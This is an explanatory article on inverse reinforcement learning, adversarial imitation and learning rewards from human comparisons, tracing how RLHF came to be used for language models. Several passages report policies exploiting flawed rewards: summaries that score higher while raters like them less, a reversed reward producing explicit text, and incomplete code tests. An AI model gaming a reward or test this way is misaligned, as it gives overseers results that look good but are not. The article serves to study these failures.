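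The method already had weaknesses, though. If the sample contained no demonstrations, the learner could raise the demonstrations' reward without limit while the estimated sum did not change, and this often happened until the researchers mixed demonstrations into each sample. Learning a reward directly from camera pixels failed because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations. The 85 per cent success rate came from a policy trained alongside the reward. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a new policy on it, pouring succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. They pointed out that one could keep the policy and discard the reward.

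### Replacing the sum with a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to recover a reward when the goal is only imitation. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits the same situations, and takes the same actions in them, about as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, pursues that match directly by training two models. A neural network called the discriminator learns to classify single steps as the expert's or the policy's, and the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Once the discriminator can only guess, the frequencies match. GAIL needs samples of the expert's and the policy's behaviour, but no normalising sum.

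On most of the larger simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning outperformed GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in simulation, about as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

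GAIL produces a policy and no lasting reward, because a classifier that says 50 per cent everywhere has no preferences to pass on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building the policy's own probabilities into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that action a in state s came from the demonstrator, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. The function f is a neural network, and it becomes the learned reward. Training repeats four steps:

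1. Run the policy and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell steps in these recordings from steps in the demonstrations, which adjusts f.
3. Set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π.
4. Improve the policy on this reward, then return to step 1.

In the courier example, each route counts as a single action. He took the canal path on 50 per cent of trips, the high street on 30 per cent and the back lane on 20 per cent. The table assumes that the classifier is as accurate as possible at each stage.

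| Route | Robot's share, early | D | Reward | Robot's share, later | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 33% | 60% | 0.41 | 90% | 36% | −0.59 |
| High street | 33% | 47% | −0.11 | 5% | 86% | 1.79 |
| Back lane | 33% | 38% | −0.51 | 5% | 80% | 1.39 |

At first the robot takes each route equally often, so the canal path earns the highest reward. If the robot then takes the canal on 90 per cent of trips, the canal earns the lowest. Once the robot takes each route as often as the courier does, D is 50 per cent for every route and the reward in step 3 is zero. But f is still 0.51 higher for the canal than for the high street (the logarithm of 50/30), so the learned preference remains.

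In longer tasks, f at this point also includes the long-run value of where an action leads, which depends on the particular environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward for each state and a separate potential-shaping term, then kept only the reward. They tested this reward in a changed environment by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had trained on the undamaged robot scored −59 and did not move forward.

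Without such changes, adversarial IRL and GAIL did about equally well. On Half-Cheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. On Ant it scored 1,239 and the expert 1,538.

An earlier version of the idea classified whole trajectories instead of single steps. Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine proposed it in 2016 as theory, and when Fu and colleagues implemented it, it failed on every task except a pendulum. On Half-Cheetah it scored −671, far below random behaviour, because the classifier overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, had co-written the 2016 proposal, so he knew the adversarial approach to IRL when no one had yet shown that it worked.

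### Why the loop is unstable

As the table shows, one source of trouble is that the reward depends on what the policy is currently doing. A large change in the policy can reverse the reward, and the two can keep changing in response to each other without settling. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it relies on estimates of how much reward each state leads to, and those estimates come from earlier versions of the reward. Finn and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, limited how far the policy could move in one update.

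A classifier that is too good also causes trouble. With only a few demonstrations, a large network can memorise them. It then recognises the courier's 100 recorded trips and rejects everything else, including a trip he might well have made on another day. All the robot's trips score about equally badly, so the policy can't learn which ones were closer to the courier's.

### Atari in 2018

Tucker and colleagues took adversarial IRL from simulated robots to video games, which are much harder for the method. An Atari agent receives 28,224 numbers describing the screen, whereas a simulated humanoid's state has 376. Rewards in games also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Experts may also dodge an obstacle to either the left or the right, and a learner that rewards both directions about equally may swerve too little and crash.

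As a baseline, they gave adversarial IRL networks suited to images and otherwise changed as little as possible. The demonstrations were eight recordings of a program trained on the true score. This baseline never did better than random play on Atari. They then made three changes:

- They trained the classifier on steps from several recent versions of the policy, instead of only the latest 1,024 steps.
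- They rescaled the reward after each classifier update so that its average and spread stayed constant.
- They compressed each screen into a short code, using a network that they had designed to keep small moving objects such as a ball.

In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played nearly as well as the expert, although results varied widely between runs. In Enduro, the baseline scored zero and the improved versions scored some points, but the expert scored over 400. The improved versions had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

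Tucker and colleagues blamed the variance of adversarial training, and overfitting in particular. To test for overfitting, they showed the classifier new recordings of the same expert. A classifier that has learned nothing specific to its training recordings should reject about half of these, and the baseline rejected far more. Training on more of the policy's steps cut the error sharply in both games. On Enduro, compressing the screens reduced overfitting even more but improved the agent's play less than the extra steps did, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

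The experiment cannot show that IRL in general was unable to learn Atari, because it covers one family of algorithms and reports scores for two games. It also gave the learner only eight demonstrations, while the agents in the 2017 experiments received thousands of comparisons throughout training. According to Tucker and colleagues, Aytar's group had already beaten average human scores on three of the hardest games by imitating YouTube videos, though with a different method.

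The result also came a year too late to influence the 2017 paper, which gave a different reason for setting IRL aside. Still, a team that wanted to train Atari agents from screen images in early 2017 had no working IRL method. Finn and colleagues had failed with raw pixels, and Tucker and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to apply IRL to video games. That method, by Uchibe, rarely beat behavioural cloning.

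### What fitting to comparisons avoids

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is ordinary classification, with people's choices as the labels. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a separate phase from improving the policy, so it doesn't involve running a policy or estimating a sum over trajectories.

Like preference learning, adversarial IRL trains a classifier without solving a full reinforcement learning problem inside it, so the more important difference between them is in the labels. If the dispatcher prefers the canal trip to the back lane trip, her answer remains correct however the robot changes its habits. The best adversarial classifier, however, changes whenever the policy does. In the table, the canal's reward fell from 0.41 to −0.59 although neither the canal nor the courier's behaviour had changed.

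Rewards learned from comparisons can still change during training, since the 2017 reward model kept learning while the agents trained on it. But a reward model fitted to a growing set of consistent answers has a fixed target to converge on.

### Simulated robots after 2018

Three years later, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) to find out which details of these methods matter. They varied more than 50 design choices on ten simulated control tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task.

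Adversarial training gave excellent results on the four easiest tasks, including Half-Cheetah and Ant, without special measures to restrain the classifier. Harder tasks, such as the humanoid and a five-fingered hand, did need them, but standard remedies for overfitting often worked about as well as techniques invented for adversarial training. Without such remedies, the best learning rate for the classifier was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. This fits the account of instability above, because a classifier that learns slowly changes the reward slowly.

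This is good evidence that instability was an engineering problem with solutions, at least for simulated robots. Three of the findings complicate it.

The researchers chose the best settings by measuring each agent's score on the true reward. Someone who uses IRL because she cannot write down the reward has no such score and would have to tune dozens of settings some other way.

Some earlier successes may also have depended less on imitation than they seemed to. GAIL's original reward is always positive, so a robot collects more of it just by staying upright and making the episode last longer. On tasks that end when the robot falls, this reward did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared once Orsini and colleagues corrected for episode length. The 2017 preference experiments had avoided a similar problem by removing the episode endings that revealed the goal.

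The third complication is that human demonstrations gave different results from recordings of trained programs. The classifier overfitted more easily to human quirks, such as pausing to think. The reward formula from adversarial IRL worked best with program demonstrations, while GAIL's formula worked better with human ones. This pattern is tentative because only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had usable human data. The difference still matters for AI alignment because the demonstrators there are people, whereas Fu and colleagues and Tucker and colleagues had both used programs.

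Orsini and colleagues also tested a remedy proposed by Ho and Ermon, starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. It gave very little benefit in most tasks. The cloned policy soon got worse because its first rewards came from an untrained classifier. By contrast, starting from imitation had saved human time in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues.

### Removing the adversary

Other researchers stopped training the reward and policy against each other. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a single set-up, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

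Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train one network, Q, that estimates the long-run reward of taking each action in each state. Both the policy and the reward follow from it:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, ·))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of the next state

The sum runs over the actions available in one state, and the value of a state is the logarithm of that sum. If Q for a street is −6.0 and the junction at its far end has a value of −5.5, then, ignoring γ, the reward of the street is −0.5, the company's price for one minute. Ziebart's partial sums at each junction served the same purpose in 2008, but he calculated them exactly from a map, while IQ-Learn trains a network to estimate them from experience. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the sum is easy to compute. A robot arm with continuous forces has infinitely many actions, so IQ-Learn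 still has to train a separate policy for it.

A given Q determines both the policy and the reward, so training searches for one function instead of balancing two. In theory the objective has only one peak. Garg and colleagues report expert-level play on Atari, with scores three to seven times those of earlier imitation methods and a third of the practice. They also report that the learned rewards correlate strongly with the true ones. If these results hold generally, IRL can work on Atari, and the adversarial loop caused the 2018 failure.

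All these advances came after OpenAI and DeepMind had settled on comparisons. They show that the technical obstacle was temporary, but not whether it mattered at the time.

### Comparison-trained rewards break too

A reward model fitted to comparisons can also fail when someone trains a new policy on it. This happened on Atari with Ibarz's frozen reward models, and McKinney and colleagues later studied the causes in simpler settings, where a program answered the comparisons according to the true reward.

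An experiment on Half-Cheetah varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of questions, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better, but agents trained from scratch on its finished reward model became worse. This is probably because a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, where the reward model has almost no data.

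Their other example has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so the comparisons provided little information about it, and a single reward network sometimes gave places there a high reward by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. Averaging five networks removed the failures because the networks seldom made the same error. The original agents did equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the difference.

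Both tasks are simple and used no human raters, so they cannot show how often such failures occur in large systems. But McKinney and colleagues cite work on language models in which Bai's group found that a reward model predicted people's choices less accurately among the answers it scored highest.

The pouring robot of 2016 had failed in the same way, so the weakness is not limited to either demonstrations or preferences. IRL sometimes did better. Fu and colleagues had used a learned reward to train a new policy for a damaged robot. McKinney and colleagues report that Ni's group learned rewards from demonstrations, and that new agents trained on those rewards reached the expert's level.

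The methods differ in how they can correct the reward when the policy starts to do something new. The dispatcher can look at two of the robot's latest trips and say which is better, even if both are poor. An adversarial classifier can be refitted to the robot's new behaviour repeatedly, but it still compares that behaviour with the same 100 trips the courier recorded. If it has memorised those trips, it will reject both of the robot's new trips with equal confidence.

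## Why did comparisons suit language models?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers published three papers that applied the 2017 method to text. Christiano co-wrote all three, which partly explains the continuity. Text also removed several difficulties that agents had met in robotics and Atari games. Some features of text would have helped IRL too, so not all of them are reasons to prefer comparisons.

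### A policy that can already write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and during pretraining it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. This is behavioural cloning with millions of writers as the demonstrators, so the model can write fluently before anyone judges its answers. Ibarz's Atari agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge from comparisons alone, because neither of the clips being compared showed anything worth preferring. But when a pretrained model answers a question several times, some answers are usually better than others, so a rater can choose between them.

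Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested how few choices a pretrained language model needs. They gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens. Contractors saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most positive in one version of the task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on 5,000 such choices, the researchers had workers from the same labelling company, Scale AI, compare the new model with the original. The workers preferred the new model's continuations 88 per cent of the time for positivity and 86 per cent for description. Because the same workforce supplied the training choices, this shows that the model had learned its raters' preferences, but not that those preferences were the right ones. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the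 same result. The researchers suggest that these tasks need little data because a pretrained model can already recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

The reward model benefits from pretraining too. In 2017 it had to learn what a car or a falling robot looked like from the raters' choices alone. For text, researchers build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8, so what the model had already learned about language was at least as useful as extra human judgements.

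### Several answers to one prompt

Language models make it easy to compare two answers to the same prompt, because the researcher only has to supply the prompt again. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers differ. The two clips in a 2017 comparison usually began in different situations, because starting both from the same one, as in Wilson's pairs, requires an environment that can return to any chosen state.

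Reading the prompt takes time, so raters usually judge more than two answers to it. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them can provide up to 18.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for a single pair. But the comparisons in a ranking are not independent. When the researchers shuffled comparisons from different prompts together as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt together.

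Judging text takes longer than judging a clip of a game. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours to label. That is roughly two minutes or more per comparison, whereas the 2017 contractors took three to five seconds. Contractors spent some of that time writing down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had known the story.

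Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters for scores from one to ten. Good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved and they adjusted to its new standard. Asking raters to choose the best answer avoids both problems. As in 2017, this evidence comes from running the project, not from a controlled test, but it comes from real raters on a task without a correct answer.

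### No outside world

A robot has to learn what its actions will lead to, whereas choosing a token in text leads to the same text with that token added. Ouyang and colleagues simplified the problem further by treating a whole answer as one move. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The rater therefore doesn't have to say which sentence was at fault, and the reward model doesn't have to score each token.

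This setting makes one of IRL's advantages, a reward that transfers to a new environment, less valuable. A chatbot that answers a prompt never has to cope with a change like the one that Fu's damaged robot faced. (An agent that browses the web or runs programs does have an outside world, so the simplification does not extend to it.)

Knowing the consequences of each action also helps IRL, because it removes the need for a simulator or a map. But IRL still requires a normalising sum over all possible outputs. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a single post has about 10²²⁶ possible 48-token summaries. A reward model fitted to comparisons needs only the few summaries that the rater saw.

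### A penalty for drifting

Every learned reward is wrong somewhere, and reinforcement learning tends to find the errors. A pretrained model offers a defence that the 2017 agents lacked, which is a starting policy good enough to be worth staying close to. The three OpenAI projects all trained the policy on a modified reward:

R = r − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses points if training has made it more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, so an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about a third of a point.

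Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would be best under a limit of this kind:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r / β)

The formula shows that the penalty is much better at preventing nonsense than at preventing plausible mistakes, such as the persuasive wrong answers that misled Wen's readers. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a string of gibberish two points above a good answer. With β at 0.05, this multiplies the gibberish's odds relative to the good answer by exp(40), or about 10¹⁷. But if the gibberish is 40 tokens long and the starting model gives each token a thousandth of the probability of a sensible one, its odds began at 10⁻¹²⁰, so the policy will still never write it. If the reward model makes the same mistake about a fluent, confident, false answer that was only a thousand times less likely than the good one under the starting model, the factor of 10¹⁷ overwhelms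 that difference, and the policy will learn to write the false answer.

Two training runs by Ziegler and colleagues support this. In one, they rewarded a policy for positive sentiment and removed the penalty that kept its output close to natural language. It wrote strings of repeated cheerful words with no grammar. In the other, a programming error reversed the reward but left the penalty in place. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text down heavily, so the model learned overnight to write such text fluently in response to any opening.

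Stiennon and colleagues tested the penalty by training several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different penalty strength. As a policy moved away from its starting point, raters at first liked its summaries more. With weaker penalties, the summaries got worse while the reward model's predictions for them kept rising, and eventually it gave higher scores to summaries that raters liked less. Ibarz's frozen reward models failed the same way on Atari. A penalty delays this failure, but developers still have to decide when to stop optimizing.

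Keeping the model close to its starting point also did not preserve all of its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model never fully reversed the losses on the tests they checked. Mixing in some next-token prediction on pretraining text worked better, though the models still lagged on some tests.

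### From copied sentences to better summaries

Summaries were a harder test than style because they can go wrong in many ways and no program can reliably identify the better of two. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, using 60,000 human choices for each. They had raters compare its summaries with five alternatives. Each figure is the share of 1,024 texts on which a majority of three raters chose the trained model.

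| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before any fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| Summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96 per cent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the source text. The model had learned to copy rather than summarise. It took whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news, although it learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Copying kept its summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with eight of 30 from the supervised model, which paraphrased more but often mixed up names and events.

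Contractors were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, and nothing in the instructions discouraged copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors relied on checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is quick. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four summaries about 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a contractor agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers collected labels continuously while the policy trained, as in 2017, which made it hard to catch poor labelling before it influenced the model.

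Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected data, sending contractors large batches of comparisons and retraining the models between batches. They also trained each contractor, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked the contractor's choices against their own. Contractors then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The policies were also larger, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and all began from supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.

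The main test compared each model's summaries with those that people had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. For the larger comparison-trained model, the figure was about 70 per cent, or about 65 after an adjustment for length. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which raters liked, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

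These results show that a policy can do better than the demonstrations it started from, which imitation alone gives no reason to expect. But the reference summaries came from Reddit users finishing off a post, not from skilled writers taking care over a task, so a model that outperforms them has not necessarily outperformed the best demonstrations people could write. The comparison-trained models also did well on news articles without further training. The larger one nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it wrote much shorter summaries.

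### What demonstrations achieved in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors produced the data, which the researchers used in three stages to turn versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters into InstructGPT.

| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
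| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11% | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

The rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each prompt had. Contractors did no labelling for the third stage because the reward model scored the answers instead.

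Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Putting some well-chosen examples in GPT-3's prompt improved its answers, supervised fine-tuning improved them more, and RLHF improved them further. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73 per cent of the time.

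That last figure is the best available measure of what comparisons added in this project, but it probably overstates their contribution. Contractors wrote most of the prompts for the supervised stage, while most of the reward model's prompts, like the test prompts, came from customers. The second and third stages therefore also gave the model practice on the kind of request it would be tested on. The written answers were also short, and half of those to contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. The researchers had generated some of these examples automatically, by recombining examples that contractors had supplied along with an instruction. A supervised model trained on longer answers to customers' own questions might have lost by less.

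Other evidence from the project supports the use of demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different large public collection of language tasks. Both models won fewer than a third of their contests against the one trained on 12,725 purpose-made examples. The quality and relevance of the demonstrations evidently mattered more than their number.

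A company that had already trained a large language model could add RLHF with little extra computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 per cent of the computing used for pretraining.

### Adversarial training on text

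Researchers tried an equivalent of IRL for text before RLHF reached language models. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treated a text generator as a policy, trained a classifier to tell its sentences from human ones, and used the classifier's output as the reward. GAIL, published the same year, used the same arrangement with robot demonstrations instead of written sentences.

Adversarial training had worked well for images, where the classifier's output shows how to change every pixel slightly to make a picture more convincing. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because no word lies 1 per cent of the way from "canal" to "street". Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. But the classifier could score only complete sentences, which didn't show which words had been good choices. At each word, their method therefore samples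 several ways to finish the sentence and averages the classifier's scores. For a 100-token answer with ten completions from each position, that means generating almost 50,000 extra tokens.

*Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, still called SeqGAN's results promising and listed several methods that built on it. *InitialGAN* (2022) described an adversarial method that beat ordinary next-word prediction without first using it to pretrain the generator, and claimed to be the first to do so, to its authors' knowledge. If that is right, adversarial methods had relied on ordinary pretraining for much of their ability for six years. The same paper names slow training as a major limitation. An adversarial generator has to write its sentences one word at a time during training, whereas next-word prediction can process every position in a text at once. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022)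 also notes in passing that other architectures had overtaken adversarial ones at generating language.

These are weak grounds for saying that adversarial training could never have improved a large language model. InitialGAN used a small recurrent network, and the claim about pretraining concerns generators trained from scratch, while a developer in 2020 would have started from GPT-3. The stronger objection is that adversarial training stops when the classifier can no longer tell the model's text from human text, and next-word prediction on human text already aims at that. A developer who wanted answers better than those in the data would need some other signal.

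Comparisons also had a practical advantage, because researchers could collect them in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained. Ziegler and colleagues recommended this after finding it hard to collect labels, fit the reward model and train the policy all at once. A fault in any part broke the whole run, and they could not debug the parts separately. Stiennon's project used the batch approach. Adversarial training cannot freeze its classifier for long, because the classifier goes out of date as soon as the policy changes.

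### Would better demonstrations have been enough?

Some researchers suspect that much of RLHF's success comes from something other than the comparisons, such as the practice the model gets on its own output. A model trained only on human text has never had to continue from its own mistakes in training. Suppose a policy errs at 1 per cent of steps and never recovers from an error. Over 100 steps, an average of 37 will come at or after a mistake, whereas a policy that recovered immediately would spend an average of one step in error. Language models often do recover from a bad sentence, so their errors do less damage than in this example. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has written itself, so it can learn to avoid its errors or recover from them. IRL and adversarial imitation would provide this benefit too.

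Stiennon and colleagues provide a useful test of this view, although they designed it for another purpose. They had a supervised model write many summaries of each post, then kept the one that scored highest on either a reward model trained on human comparisons or ROUGE. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the human reference, so it amounts to a crude reward based on demonstrations. They did not train the model further, so it got no practice on its own output. Choosing by ROUGE did not consistently improve quality, and its benefit peaked earlier and much lower than the reward model's. Comparisons therefore supplied information about quality that overlap with the references did not.

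The researchers also took pairs of summaries from a model that had already trained on comparisons, and checked whether the supervised model, which had learned from demonstrations, gave higher probability to the summary people preferred. It did no better than chance, while their reward models picked the preferred summary 62 per cent of the time.

The other version of the argument is that developers could have got the same results by writing better demonstrations. The usual evidence is *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Raters tended to prefer the model's answers to those of Alpaca, a model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples, and, by a smaller margin, to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They judged its answers at least as good as those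 of Google's Bard 58 per cent of the time, but generally preferred those of Claude and GPT-4.

Comparing LIMA with DaVinci003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models had different pretraining. A better starting model for LIMA could hide a benefit of training on preference comparisons. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to four of ten malicious requests, mostly when the harmful purpose was implicit. The results do show that a strong pretrained model needs few demonstrations to become a competent assistant, as the InstructGPT data had already suggested.

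The decisive experiment would give one team of contractors a fixed number of hours to write excellent answers and another team the same number of hours to compare answers, then train the same model on each team's work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test required this but said they could not afford it. The closest later substitute, a 2025 study by Raghavendra and colleagues, divided budgets by number of examples instead of hours. Its finding that written answers work best when examples are few fits LIMA. Practice on new answers cannot explain the gain from comparisons at its larger budgets, because the study used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of pairs.

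On this evidence, demonstrations account for much of the improvement from a raw model to a usable one, and comparisons add something that more demonstrations of ordinary quality do not. It is unknown how much comparisons would add to demonstrations written by experts with plenty of time.

### Other sources of reward

Once a developer has a policy that writes fluent answers and a procedure that trains it on scores, the scores need not come from people. By late 2026 human comparisons are one source of reward among several. A model can do the comparing, which Lambert says became practical with models as capable as GPT-4. Anthropic had tried this in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between two answers using a list of written principles. Developers also write rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and have a model mark answers against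 them.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution or run code against tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model this way and released it in January 2025. Checking answers this way requires no rater or reward model, which removes one thing for the policy to exploit, but the check can be incomplete, as the simple tests in Wen's programming experiment were.

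All these methods keep the features that made comparisons suit language models. The model samples its own answers to a prompt, and something judges the finished text. The methods differ in which requests they can cover. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the customer prompts OpenAI used in the InstructGPT project, while classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent. Use has changed since 2022, but no program can check whether a short story is good, so developers still need a person, or a model standing in for one, to judge the answers to such requests.

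## Is preference training itself a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

If fitting a reward model to comparisons is a kind of IRL, then comparisons changed the data IRL uses rather than displacing it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a special case of IRL. That is correct if IRL means inferring a reward from any choice a person makes, but most preference training does not qualify if IRL means explaining how someone acts in pursuit of a goal.

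### From every route to two

The mathematical link between the two methods takes one step to show. Adding eight points to each of the delivery company's rewards makes the canal path worth 2, the high street 1 and the back lane 0, and leaves every probability unchanged. The normalising sum is then exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0), or about 11.11. Under the maximum-entropy formula, a courier takes the canal path with probability 0.665, the high street with 0.245 and the back lane with 0.090.

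Now ignore his trips down the back lane. Among the rest, the canal's share is

P(canal) / (P(canal) + P(high street)) = (exp(2) / Z) / (exp(2) / Z + exp(1) / Z) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.731

Z divides every term, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry formula. A dispatcher with the same reward who follows that formula also picks the canal trip over the high street trip with probability 0.731.

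The step works because, under the maximum-entropy formula, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real choices often lack it. Suppose the canal has a second towpath on the opposite bank, just as good as the first. The formula counts it as another option worth 2, so the canal's total share rises from 67 to 80 per cent. A courier who doesn't care which bank he walks on would probably use the canal about as often as before. The dispatcher avoids this problem because she sees only two trips.

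The algebra also doesn't show whether the courier and the dispatcher share a reward. It shows only that her answers and his trips reveal the same reward if she chooses between two routes as he would if all the others were closed.

For language models, the link needs a further condition. Zeng's group starts from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. With its normalising sum Z, it reads

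π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

When this formula is restricted to two answers, Z cancels but π₀ remains. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is the Bradley–Terry formula only if the starting model treats all answers as equally likely. Real starting models favor some answers over others. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the starting model | Probability under the best policy |
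|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 32% |
| B | 1 | 40% | 47% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 21% |

A rater with these rewards prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time. A writer who follows the formula, and whose habits match the starting model, is four times as likely to write B as A before rewards are taken into account. With the rewards included, she writes A in only 40 per cent of the cases where she writes one of the two. A learner can infer the same rewards from her answers as from the rater's choices only if it corrects for her habits.

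### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) made the broadest version of the claim in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Dragan had co-written the 2016 proposal for cooperative IRL, and the 2017 authors had already described their own method as an instance of it. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for a trajectory or a mixture of trajectories:

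P(option) = exp(b × R(option)) / sum of exp(b × R) over all the options

R(option) is the average reward of the trajectories the option represents, and b measures how reliably the person chooses high-reward options. This model extends maximum-entropy IRL's assumption of noisy rationality to behavior other than demonstrations.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could produce | That trajectory |
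| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | The trip cut short, or the trip the robot had planned |
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push, including none | The planned movement, bent by the push |
| Instruction in words | Everything the person might say | An average over the trajectories that fit the words |

In practice, this lets a learner combine different kinds of evidence in one calculation. The courier's 100 trips cannot distinguish the company's reward from the rival reward that deducts half a point per crossing and ignores time, so a learner that initially gave the two equal probability would still do so after observing all 100.

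Then the dispatcher says she prefers the high street to the hour-long detour. That answer is almost certain under the company's reward but has a 27 per cent chance under the rival, so the probability of the company's reward rises to 79 per cent. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 93 per cent.

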